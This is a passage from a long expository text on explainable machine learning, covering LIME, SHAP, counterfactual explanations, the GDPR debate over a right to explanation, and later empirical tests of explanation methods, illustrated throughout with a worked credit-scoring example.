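A stronger interaction between the inputs can cause a larger problem. If the last term of the formula were −30AB instead of +10AB, a long-held job would help an applicant with a missed payment and hurt one with a clean record. The job's coefficient would be −5 with equal weights, 0 if the weight were halved with each change, and +4 if it were divided by four each time. The choice of weights would therefore determine whether the job counted against the applicant, disappeared from the explanation or counted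 in their favour.

*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical study of LIME, shows that an unlucky kernel width can give an important input a coefficient of zero. Another, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), shows that a coefficient can change sign as the width varies. It recommends large widths to avoid the worst behaviour and considers the default setting satisfactory. However, *OptiLIME* (2020) found that a large width makes explanations fit the model less closely near the case being explained, although it also makes them more stable from one run to the next. According to *BayLIME* (2020), there is no effective way to find the best setting.

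### SHAP: averaging over every order

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), partly because LIME's weights had no firm justification. They based it on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the people who contributed. SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs in the same way.

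To calculate Shapley values, we must decide what it means for an input to be absent. The simplest choice is to pick a reference applicant and use that person's value for any absent input. We then start with the reference applicant's values and replace them one at a time with those of the applicant whose score we are explaining, recording how the score changes at each step. The size of a change may depend on the order, so we average each input's changes over all possible orders.

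Suppose the reference has a long-held job and a clean record, so A = B = 1 and the score is 70. The refused applicant's values can be introduced in two orders.

| Order | Change due to A | Change due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 70 to 50: −20 | 50 to 30: −20 |
| B first, then A | 40 to 30: −10 | 70 to 40: −30 |
| Average | −15 | −25 |

The Shapley values are therefore −15 for the job and −25 for the payment record. They add up to −40, the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

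For a model with n inputs, the general formula for the value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is how much the output differs from the reference output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The second bracket is the change caused by adding input i to S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is 1/2 for both possible sets, which gives the simple average in the table.

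Researchers justify the formula with four axioms, which Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity.

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference in output.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always contribute equally receive equal values.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the output receives zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two.

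We can also work out the credit example from the axioms, without the table of orders. By linearity, we can treat the terms 10A, 20B and 10AB separately. The first subtracts 10 points, all due to A, and the second subtracts 20, all due to B. The third subtracts another 10, and since A and B play equal roles in it, symmetry gives each −5. The totals are again −15 for A and −25 for B.

Lundberg and Lee state the conditions differently. They require that the attributions add up to the model's output (local accuracy), that missing inputs get zero (missingness), and that an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of inputs (consistency). Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out the proof in detail.

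They also found that if LIME's linear fit uses a particular set of weights, its coefficients are the Shapley values. These weights force the linear model to match the output exactly when all the inputs have the applicant's values and when all have the reference values. In the credit example, the fit becomes 30 + 15A + 25B. The coefficients are the same as with equal weights, but the applicant's score is now correct.

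The exact calculation is impractical for models with many inputs, because n inputs form 2ⁿ different sets. Twenty inputs form about a million sets, and 200 form more than 10⁶⁰. SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses the model's structure to simplify the calculation. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) extended SHAP to models that combine many decision trees.

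For a simple scorecard, SHAP does almost what American lenders had already done for decades. Lundberg and Lee show that if a model is linear and its inputs are independent, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's figure and the average. This is the shortfall in points that lenders compare under the Regulation B commentary. SHAP extends this to models with interactions, but its users must still choose whom to compare the applicant with.

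### The choice of reference

The uniqueness proof applies only after someone has decided how to represent an absent input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that researchers had represented absent inputs in several ways and got different attributions for the same prediction.

In the credit example, we could compare the refused applicant with someone who has A = 0 and B = 1. This person scored 50 and only just passed. Neither has held a job for long, so the job cannot account for any of the difference and receives 0, while the payment record receives −20. The bank would approve both this reference applicant and the earlier one, and both calculations are correct.

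A common alternative is to average over many references. If the four possible applicants are equally common, the average score is 47.5, and the refused applicant's values are −6.25 for the job and −11.25 for the payment record.

| Calculation | Job (A) | Payment record (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, reference score 70 | −15 | −25 |
| Shapley, reference score 50 | 0 | −20 |
| Shapley, average of all four applicants | −6.25 | −11.25 |
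| Linear fit, equal weights | 15 | 25 |
| Linear fit, halved weights | 13.3 | 23.3 |

The signs differ because the Shapley values measure what the applicant lost compared with someone else, while the linear coefficients measure what the applicant would gain from each fact.

The average has a further problem here, because no applicant scores 47.5 and the bank would refuse anyone who did. The values in the third row therefore explain why the applicant scored lower than another failing score, which is not what they want to know. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the average output may not correspond to any possible case. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the references to suit the question. Someone who asks why the bank refused them presumably wants a comparison with people it approved.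 That still leaves a choice between the references with scores of 50 and 70. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that a neutral reference may not exist.

The choice can also hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose model recommends every man and no women, regardless of how well they lift. In the company's data, 90% of applicants and all the good lifters are men. The original definition of SHAP fills in an absent input with its likely values given the inputs that are present. Once we know an applicant is a good lifter, we can infer that he is a man and that the model will recommend him. SHAP therefore gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, as if the model used them equally.

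Another version of SHAP ignores such correlations when it fills in absent inputs, and gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. This is the right answer for someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses. The version that follows correlations shows which facts help predict the output, and an auditor could mistake this for evidence that the company considers ability. A third method, which treats all combinations of inputs as equally likely, gives sex 0.50 because it starts from a baseline where the model recommends half of the applicants instead of 90%.

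A bank that must give reasons for a refusal could use any of these methods in good faith. In the credit example, the reference it chooses determines whether the letter mentions the applicant's job. A counterfactual explanation would avoid that particular choice by stating that a clean payment record alone would have been enough for approval. An analyst with access to the model can try several references and see whether the answer changes. An applicant who receives only a list of factors cannot do this, and needs at least to know whom the bank compared them with.

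## The dispute over a right to explanation in European law, 2016 to 2018

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Between those dates, lawyers and computer scientists argued about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. No article of the GDPR is called a right to explanation, so they disagreed about how to read a few short phrases. Two of the scholars who denied that the right existed also proposed a form of explanation that organisations could give anyway.

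### The provisions

The articles of the GDPR are binding. The recitals, which are the numbered paragraphs of its preamble, only help readers to interpret them.

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | An organisation that obtains data about a person, from them or from someone else, must tell them if it uses automated decision-making. At least for decisions covered by Article 22, it must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and envisaged consequences. |
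| Article 15 | The organisation must give the same information to people who ask for it. |
| Article 22 | People have a right not to face decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. |
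| Recital 71 | The safeguards should also include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". |

Suppose the bank in the credit example takes applications online and its software automatically refuses the applicant who scored 30. Recital 71 lists such a refusal as an example of a significant effect. If the bank relies on the contract exception, the applicant can ask for an employee to review the case and can contest the result. The dispute was over whether the bank must also tell the applicant why they scored 30.

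### The claim that there was a right

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told a technical audience that the law would "effectively create" such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. A person could then find out which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

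According to Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), the legal argument for such a right originally relied on Recital 71. A later version dropped the recital and relied on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Articles 13 and 14.

Goodman and Flaxman's paper attracted wide press coverage. They pointed out that the GDPR applied directly in every member state and covered companies outside the EU that handled European residents' data. The maximum fine was €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater, so a large company could owe billions.

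### The case for a narrower right

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that people had only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. On this reading, the bank could say in advance that it scores applicants on their job and payment record and uses the score to decide, but it would not have to say afterwards why a particular applicant got 30 points.

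They first pointed out that the safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include explanation. Only Recital 71 mentions it, and the European Court of Justice had held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The drafting history suggested that the omission was deliberate. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding article, but the negotiators left it in the recital, as the Council of the EU had suggested.

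They argued that an organisation has to give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 around the time it obtains the data, before it has made any decision, so the information can't include the reasons for the decision.

Article 15 is harder to dismiss as a source of the right because people can use it at any time, including after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that its wording is the same as in Articles 13 and 14. They also argued that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, which would make little sense if the article were about decisions already taken.

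They found support in cases under the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a credit agency, had to reveal on request which data it had used, but could keep its formula, the weights and the comparison groups secret.

However, the case is weak evidence about what "logic involved" means, because the court held that a human had made the actual decision and so declined to rule on how much of the logic an organisation must disclose. Austria's data protection commission had once taken the view that people could learn the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets.

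Wachter and colleagues warned that the law might prove "toothless" and recommended changes. They accepted that courts might still find a right to explanation in Article 15, or infer one from Article 22 because people can hardly contest a decision they don't understand. Their conclusion was therefore more cautious than their title. The EU's highest court settled much of the question in rulings from 2023 onwards.

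### What makes information "meaningful"

Selbst and Powles argued that the debate had neglected the word "meaningful". The 1995 Directive had given people a right only to "knowledge of the logic involved". In their view, information is meaningful if a person without technical training can use it to exercise their rights, such as contesting a decision or working out whether they have a claim for discrimination. They did not want the law to prescribe a method, because requiring organisations to list the main factors might rule out a better way of explaining a neural network.

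They also rejected the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output, so anyone who knows the whole model and their own data can work out their own result. In the credit example, an applicant who knows the formula and the pass mark can calculate that they score 30 and need 50. They could do this before the bank announced its decision, so the argument about timing would fail too.

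This reply works if the bank discloses the formula, but neither side thought that the GDPR required full disclosure. A bank that says only that it considers jobs and payment records has described its system in general terms, and the applicant still can't calculate anything. Selbst and Powles would answer that such a statement isn't meaningful. The disagreement depends on how useful the information has to be, which determinism alone cannot settle.

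Selbst and Powles had a stronger argument about the recitals. Wachter and colleagues gave little weight to Recital 71 because it was not binding, but they relied on Recital 63, which isn't binding either, to argue that trade secrets could limit what people learn. Recital 63 also states that companies can't use such interests to refuse all information. Selbst and Powles also thought that the drafting history proved little, because negotiators reject many proposals and may have thought that Articles 12 to 15 already covered the proposed right to explanation.

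The Article 29 Working Party, which represented Europe's data protection authorities, gave some support to both sides in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). In a draft quoted by Selbst and Powles, it wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how and on what basis it was made. But it also wrote that Article 15 provides for general oversight and does not entitle people to an explanation of a particular decision.

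Just before the GDPR took effect, *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Moerel and Storm, 2018) still described a lively debate between scholars who saw only a limited right to information and others who read the provisions in context. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) called the combination of Article 22 and Recital 71 a "strange mishmash of texts" that member states might interpret differently.

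### Decisions that are not fully automated

Even a generous reading of "meaningful" would not help people whose cases fall outside Article 22. The main obstacle is that the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wachter and colleagues feared that an organisation could avoid the rules by giving an employee a nominal role. The Parliament had tried to prevent this by adding "or predominantly" after "solely", but the final text left those words out.

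The legal scholar Lee Bygrave had argued for a looser reading, under which a decision counts as automated if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes official. The regulators' draft took a similar position, requiring human oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale suggested that Article 15 might also apply to some partly automated decisions, because it requires information "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. They admitted that there was too little European case law to be sure.

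### Whether a right would help

Edwards and Veale mainly argued that even a secure right to explanation would often be a poor remedy. Many people who complain about an algorithm want it to stop doing something. Mario Costeja González went to court because a Google search for his name led to an old newspaper notice about a debt he had since paid. He wanted Google to remove the link, and apparently had no interest in why the search engine ranked it so highly.

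Another of their examples is a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who searched online for names associated with different racial groups. On one website, a name associated with black people was 25% more likely to produce an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. It is unclear whether showing someone an advertisement is a "decision" or has a significant effect on them. Article 22 has stricter rules for decisions based on sensitive data such as race, but a person may need an explanation to find out whether the system used such data. The harm also fell on a group, whereas data protection law mostly gives rights to individuals.

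Edwards and Veale also had a technical concern. Methods that fit a simpler model to a complex one tend to fail to capture unusual cases, and people with unusual data may be the most likely to receive a surprising decision and ask for an explanation. They presented this as an untested possibility.

Edwards and Veale compared explanations with online privacy notices, which people accept without reading. They argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, so a right to one might make a system look accountable without giving people any control. They called this the "transparency fallacy". They preferred to use other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to have data erased and the duty to assess risky systems in advance, and to help regulators and campaign groups examine whole systems.

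These arguments are more convincing for search results and advertisements than for loans. Edwards and Veale accepted that an explanation may help someone overturn a refusal of credit, bail or welfare. Erasing a rejected applicant's data would not get them the loan.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR did not require explanations of individual decisions, but they still wanted organisations to provide them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people the smallest change to their data that would have led to a different result. An organisation can do this without describing its model, so it can keep the formula secret and use a model that nobody fully understands.

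They gave three purposes for these explanations, which the credit example can illustrate.

- To understand the decision: the applicant learns that the missed payment made the difference.
- To contest it: an applicant who never missed a payment knows which entry to dispute.
- To alter future decisions: the applicant learns what would lead to approval.

Unlike SHAP, the method needs no reference applicant, because it compares the applicant with a slightly altered version of themselves.

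### Finding the nearest counterfactual

To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for altered inputs x′ that make the following total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the person's actual inputs, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered inputs x′, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is large if f(x′) is far from y′. The second term, d, is the distance between the actual and altered inputs. The number λ determines how much reaching y′ matters. The search starts with a low λ and raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

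In the credit example, the applicant has A = 0 (no long-held job) and B = 0 (a missed payment on record), and the target is 50. The simplest measure of distance is the number of facts that change.

| A | B | Score | Changes | Total if λ = 0.001 | Total if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | 2 | 2.4 | 6 |

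If λ is 0.001, the applicant's existing data has the lowest total, so the search returns the data unchanged. Once λ exceeds 0.0025, the best answer is to remove the missed payment, which raises the score from 30 to 50. Changing only the job raises it to 40, and the bank would still refuse the loan. The bank can therefore tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their record had no missed payment.

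The squared term penalizes a score of 70 as much as a score of 30, even though the bank would approve an applicant with a 70. This makes no difference here, because reaching 70 also requires more changes than reaching 50. A bank could instead search for the smallest change that gives a score of at least 50.

Real models have inputs in different units, such as pounds and years. Wachter and colleagues put them on a common scale by dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it:

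d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

This measure tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read. It doesn't work directly for yes-or-no facts if more than half of the applicants give the same answer, because the median deviation is then zero.

### The assumptions behind a counterfactual

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) pointed out that counterfactuals resemble the reasons American lenders give when they refuse credit. Both include a few features and omit the rest, and their usefulness depends on several assumptions that people easily overlook.

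One problem is deciding what counts as near. The formula scales each change by how much applicants typically differ, which doesn't show how hard the change would be for any of them. If incomes typically differ by £10,000 and time in a job by two years, the formula treats a £5,000 pay rise and one more year in the same job as equally large changes. Some applicants can't get the pay rise but can reach the extra year by waiting.

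A person may also be unable to make the change in the data. An applicant who really missed a payment cannot undo it, and may have to wait years for it to disappear from their record. By then they may have held the same job for a long time, so both inputs will have changed. Under the bank's formula, this raises the score to 70. But if the last term were −30AB instead of +10AB, the score would be 30 again, and the applicant would be refused a second time after following a counterfactual that was correct when the bank gave it.

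Barocas and colleagues list further assumptions. The model has to stay the same, but the bank might raise its pass mark to 55 while the applicant waits. The outcome has to be a yes or no, whereas a borrower who barely passes may be offered a high interest rate. Following the advice has to affect nothing else in the person's life, but someone might turn down a better job to build up time in their current one.

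A decision often has several possible counterfactuals. If the bank's pass mark were 40, the applicant could reach it with one change, either a long-held job or a clean payment record. The bank could tell the applicant about either, and Barocas and colleagues warn that organisations have unchecked power over this choice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, which gives the applicant more options, but each one reveals a little more of a model the bank may want to keep secret.

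### Making the advice usable

Researchers on actionable recourse try to find changes that people can actually make. They replace the search for the nearest inputs with a search for the least costly action:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 50 and x′ being within the applicant's reach

Someone first has to specify which inputs the applicant can change and in which direction. Age can only increase, for example, and country of birth can't change. If the missed payment is genuine and will stay on record for years, the applicant can only keep the same job. That gives 40 points, so the search finds no solution. The applicant learns that nothing they can do now would be enough, which is disappointing but more useful than advice to have a clean record.

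Other versions of the search address some of the remaining problems. They can include the side effects of an action, such as the extra time in a job that comes with waiting. They can produce a varied set of options, so that people can pick the one that suits them. They can also aim for a score comfortably above the pass mark, in case the bank makes the model slightly stricter.

These methods need information that the bank's data do not contain. How hard it is to change jobs depends on a person's family, health and prospects, so the bank must guess or ask. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because explanations meant to respect people's autonomy can leave the organisation deciding what is good for them. A better search also cannot stop the bank from replacing its model. The bank could promise to approve anyone who makes the recommended change within a year, but it would then have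 to lend to some people its new model predicts will default.

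## What tests showed about explanation methods and their users, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 there were many ways to explain a model's output, but little evidence on whether the explanations were accurate or helped people make better decisions. Researchers have since tested both. Accuracy, or faithfulness, is hard to test because nobody has a correct explanation of a large neural network for comparison, so researchers have worked out what a faithful explanation would have to do and checked whether the popular methods do it.

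### Scrambling the network

An image classifier's saliency maps ought to change if someone replaces all its weights (the learned parameters) with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on several networks by randomising the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and comparing each new map with the original.

Maps based on the plain gradient, the measure Simonyan and colleagues had used, changed as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer. But Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it traces the calculation backwards, kept producing almost the same picture however much of the network was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided BackProp.

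In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. The network could memorise these labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer. The researchers compare this to assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

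The maps that failed looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason to call something a bird. Integrated gradients, another popular method, multiplies its gradients by the difference between the image and a blank one, so the image itself is part of the map. After randomisation, the bird was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original one. Someone looking at the map could easily have missed the change.

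*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the result of the weight test depends on the images. When the pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, both Guided BackProp and the plain gradient passed. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer either method. A map can still look right without depending on the network, so appearance is a poor way to judge maps. Passing the test also proves little, since a method that drew a new random map every time would pass.

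In 2026, *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks had the same training data and task, and differed only in the random numbers that training started from. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Each map may be faithful to its own network, because networks can reach the same answers in different ways. But a doctor who treats the highlighted part of a recording as the sign of a disease could be misled, because an equally good network might have highlighted a different part.

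### How often methods disagree

Developers can also run several methods on the same output and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into conflicting explanations. The data scientists were concerned when the methods picked out different features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the person. They didn't mind if the numbers differed, because they knew LIME and SHAP measure different things.

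Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose two methods give the following main reasons for refusing a loan.

| Rank | One method | Another method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payment | Income |
| 2 | Income | Missed payment |
| 3 | Time in current job | Length of residence |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists, here 2/3. Rank agreement is the share that hold the same position in both lists, here 0. A lender whose letter gave only the main reason would therefore give a different reason depending on the method it used.

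The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. On COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for more than one defendant. Agreement was lower on a German credit dataset with 20 features. For a model that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. For images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP ranked large segments of a picture in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

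Methods can disagree without any of them being unfaithful. As in the credit example, LIME and SHAP may both be giving correct answers to different questions. A developer has to decide which question matters, and few seem to have a good way of doing so. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. Many chose a method because they liked its theory or because it was newer. Others chose whichever explanation better matched their intuition, which is a bad rule for anyone looking for faults. LIME's explanation of the husky classifier was useful because it showed that the classifier relied on snow, which it should not have done.

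Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, but that figure is very rough because it represents 12 of these 14 people.

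Dembinsky (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. A developer who wants to settle a disagreement between explanations by measuring how well each fits the model must first choose among these metrics. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that developers can also deliberately build a discriminatory model that appears fair when examined with attribution tools.

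### What an attribution cannot tell the applicant

People tend to read attributions as advice, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can mislead them, even if the software calculates the attribution perfectly. For example, a higher income might not raise the score even if income has a positive value.

An invented example shows why. Two models score applicants on income alone, and the reference applicant earns £20,000.

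| Income | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (reference) | 40 | 40 |
| £50,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| £55,000 | 55 | 45 |

With only one input, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the reference score, or +10 in both models. But a pay rise of £5,000 would help the applicant in model 1 and hurt them in model 2. The SHAP value compares the applicant with a distant reference case, so it doesn't show how a small change in the applicant's pay would affect their score.

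The theorem applies to any attribution method that meets two requirements. The attributions must add up to the whole difference in output (the efficiency axiom), and if a model adds together a separate function of each input, an input's attribution must depend only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both.

There are also two conditions on the situation:

- The input can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the reference cases lie outside the range the applicant is asking about.
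- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and to bend differently elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them SHAP gives the right answer.

Under these conditions, suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Call their chance of being right sensitivity for the least favourable rising model and specificity for the least favourable falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

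sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0 = 1, so the attribution can't guarantee better results than a guess. The proof generalises the table. Changing a model's behaviour far from the applicant can give the attribution any value without changing the behaviour nearby.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on models that developers train on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, five of them tables of records (including credit approvals) and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, then changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared how the output changed with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which use only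 nearby cases, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. The networks were small and the datasets familiar to researchers, so the experiments can't establish how often a real lender's explanations would mislead. They do show that the failure also occurs in models that nobody designed to cause it.

The remedy is to test the model directly by running it on changed inputs, which can take many runs if the question is broad. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a better than 90% chance of detecting whether small changes to ten pixels matter. But an applicant who wants to know what a £5,000 pay rise would do needs only one run, though they can't do it without the lender's help. A counterfactual explanation essentially reports the result of such a run.

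### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin had already concluded that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can follow instead of explaining black boxes. She argued that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If the explanation matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant or borrower can't tell whether their case is one of those.

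Rudin argues that following this advice need not make models much less accurate, and her evidence includes the re-arrest and electrical grid results described earlier. More generally, when many different models fit the same records about equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple. People who understand a model can also spot and fix errors in the data, which may improve accuracy more than a cleverer algorithm would.

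Krishna and colleagues were studying explanations, not looking for the most accurate model, but their experiments also provide a small independent comparison of models. They tested logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does, alongside three more complex models.

| Model | Accuracy on German credit data | Accuracy on COMPAS risk groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74% | 84% |
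| Gradient-boosted trees | 69% | 83% |
| Random forest | 75% | 82% |
| Neural network | 70% | 84% |

The credit test had only 200 applicants, so chance could easily explain gaps of a few points. Still, there is no sign that the lender would have gained much from a more complex model.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts Rudin's criticism of post hoc explanations but objects that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. This objection is good where the task is to read letters or medical notes, but weaker where an office uses a language model for decisions it could make with a short list of rules.

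Leonelli proposes dividing the work between two systems. In a benefits office, a language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the claim. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities, would then work out eligibility using links that experts had specified. A claimant could object to a particular link. However, Leonelli describes extracting facts from text as unsolved, and a claimant whose income the language model misread would have to find the error in that step.

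The other reply is that simple models can mislead people too. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, from 2026, discusses suppressor variables, which help a model only by cancelling out noise in another input. Suppose basic pay predicts repayment and bonuses don't, but the bank's records contain only total pay and the bonus. The best formula subtracts the bonus from the total, so the bonus gets a negative weight. An applicant who reads that their bonus lowered their score may conclude that the bank sees bonuses as a bad sign, even though the formula is simple and the explanation describes it faithfully. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to such variables.

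### Clear models and missed mistakes

Experiments with people have also given mixed support for simple models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a total of 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help in a series of experiments. Some participants saw the model's formula, which had either two inputs or eight, and others saw the same predictions without the formula. Those who saw the two-input formula were better at anticipating the model's predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely. People who saw either formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes.

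The likely reason is information overload. People busy reading the formula may have paid less attention to whatever made an apartment unusual. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who can follow a calculation will notice when it goes wrong, but it does little to weaken Rudin's proposal as a protection for defendants, because a lawyer disputing a risk score can spend hours on one case and knows which facts to check.

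### Whether explanations improve decisions

In most experiments, people receive advice from an AI system and then decide for themselves. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which the system was about as accurate as the participants. This matters because explanations can seem more useful than they are when the system is much more accurate than its users. If an employee is right 70% of the time and the system 90%, anything that persuades the employee to agree more often will raise their accuracy, even if they never catch the system's errors.

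In these more even conditions, the advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks in which people choose between set options. People who received advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Most of that gain came from the advice, since explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations in comparisons with people who received advice alone, which involved 7,706 participants. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy were 10 percentage points, explanations would add 0.9 points.

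| Studies comparing explained advice with advice alone | Gain from explanations, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 |

The studies with a low risk of bias found smaller gains, too small to distinguish from zero, and Haag concludes that the true benefit is probably below the average gain. The differences between types of explanation could also be due to chance. On the whole, the later evidence supports Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations add little to advice. Some explanations may still work well in some tasks, since the results varied more between studies than chance alone would produce.

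Averages of this kind may also miss whether the employee handling a case notices that the system is wrong, which is what the affected person would care about most. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and Peters, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments with users. Many used mock-ups instead of working systems, and only a small portion measured how well people did the task. The results on trust and performance conflict. Reinhard and colleagues add that researchers often overlook error detection or treat it separately from whether people accept the system's advice. The few studies that examined error detection had conflicting results. In one, counterfactuals helped both experts and laypeople reject wrong advice, while another found explanations less effective for checking whether an output was correct.

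*How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. The maps sometimes helped, but quite often they had no effect or made people do worse. They helped less often with judging the image than with judging the AI. The lung study from the DARPA programme fits this pattern, since its radiologists learned to predict the software better than the patient's condition.

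### What people count as an explanation

These results may be weak partly because the methods produce something people wouldn't normally call an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Miller reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other, and argued that most developers had relied on their own intuitions instead. Three of Miller's findings have been especially influential.

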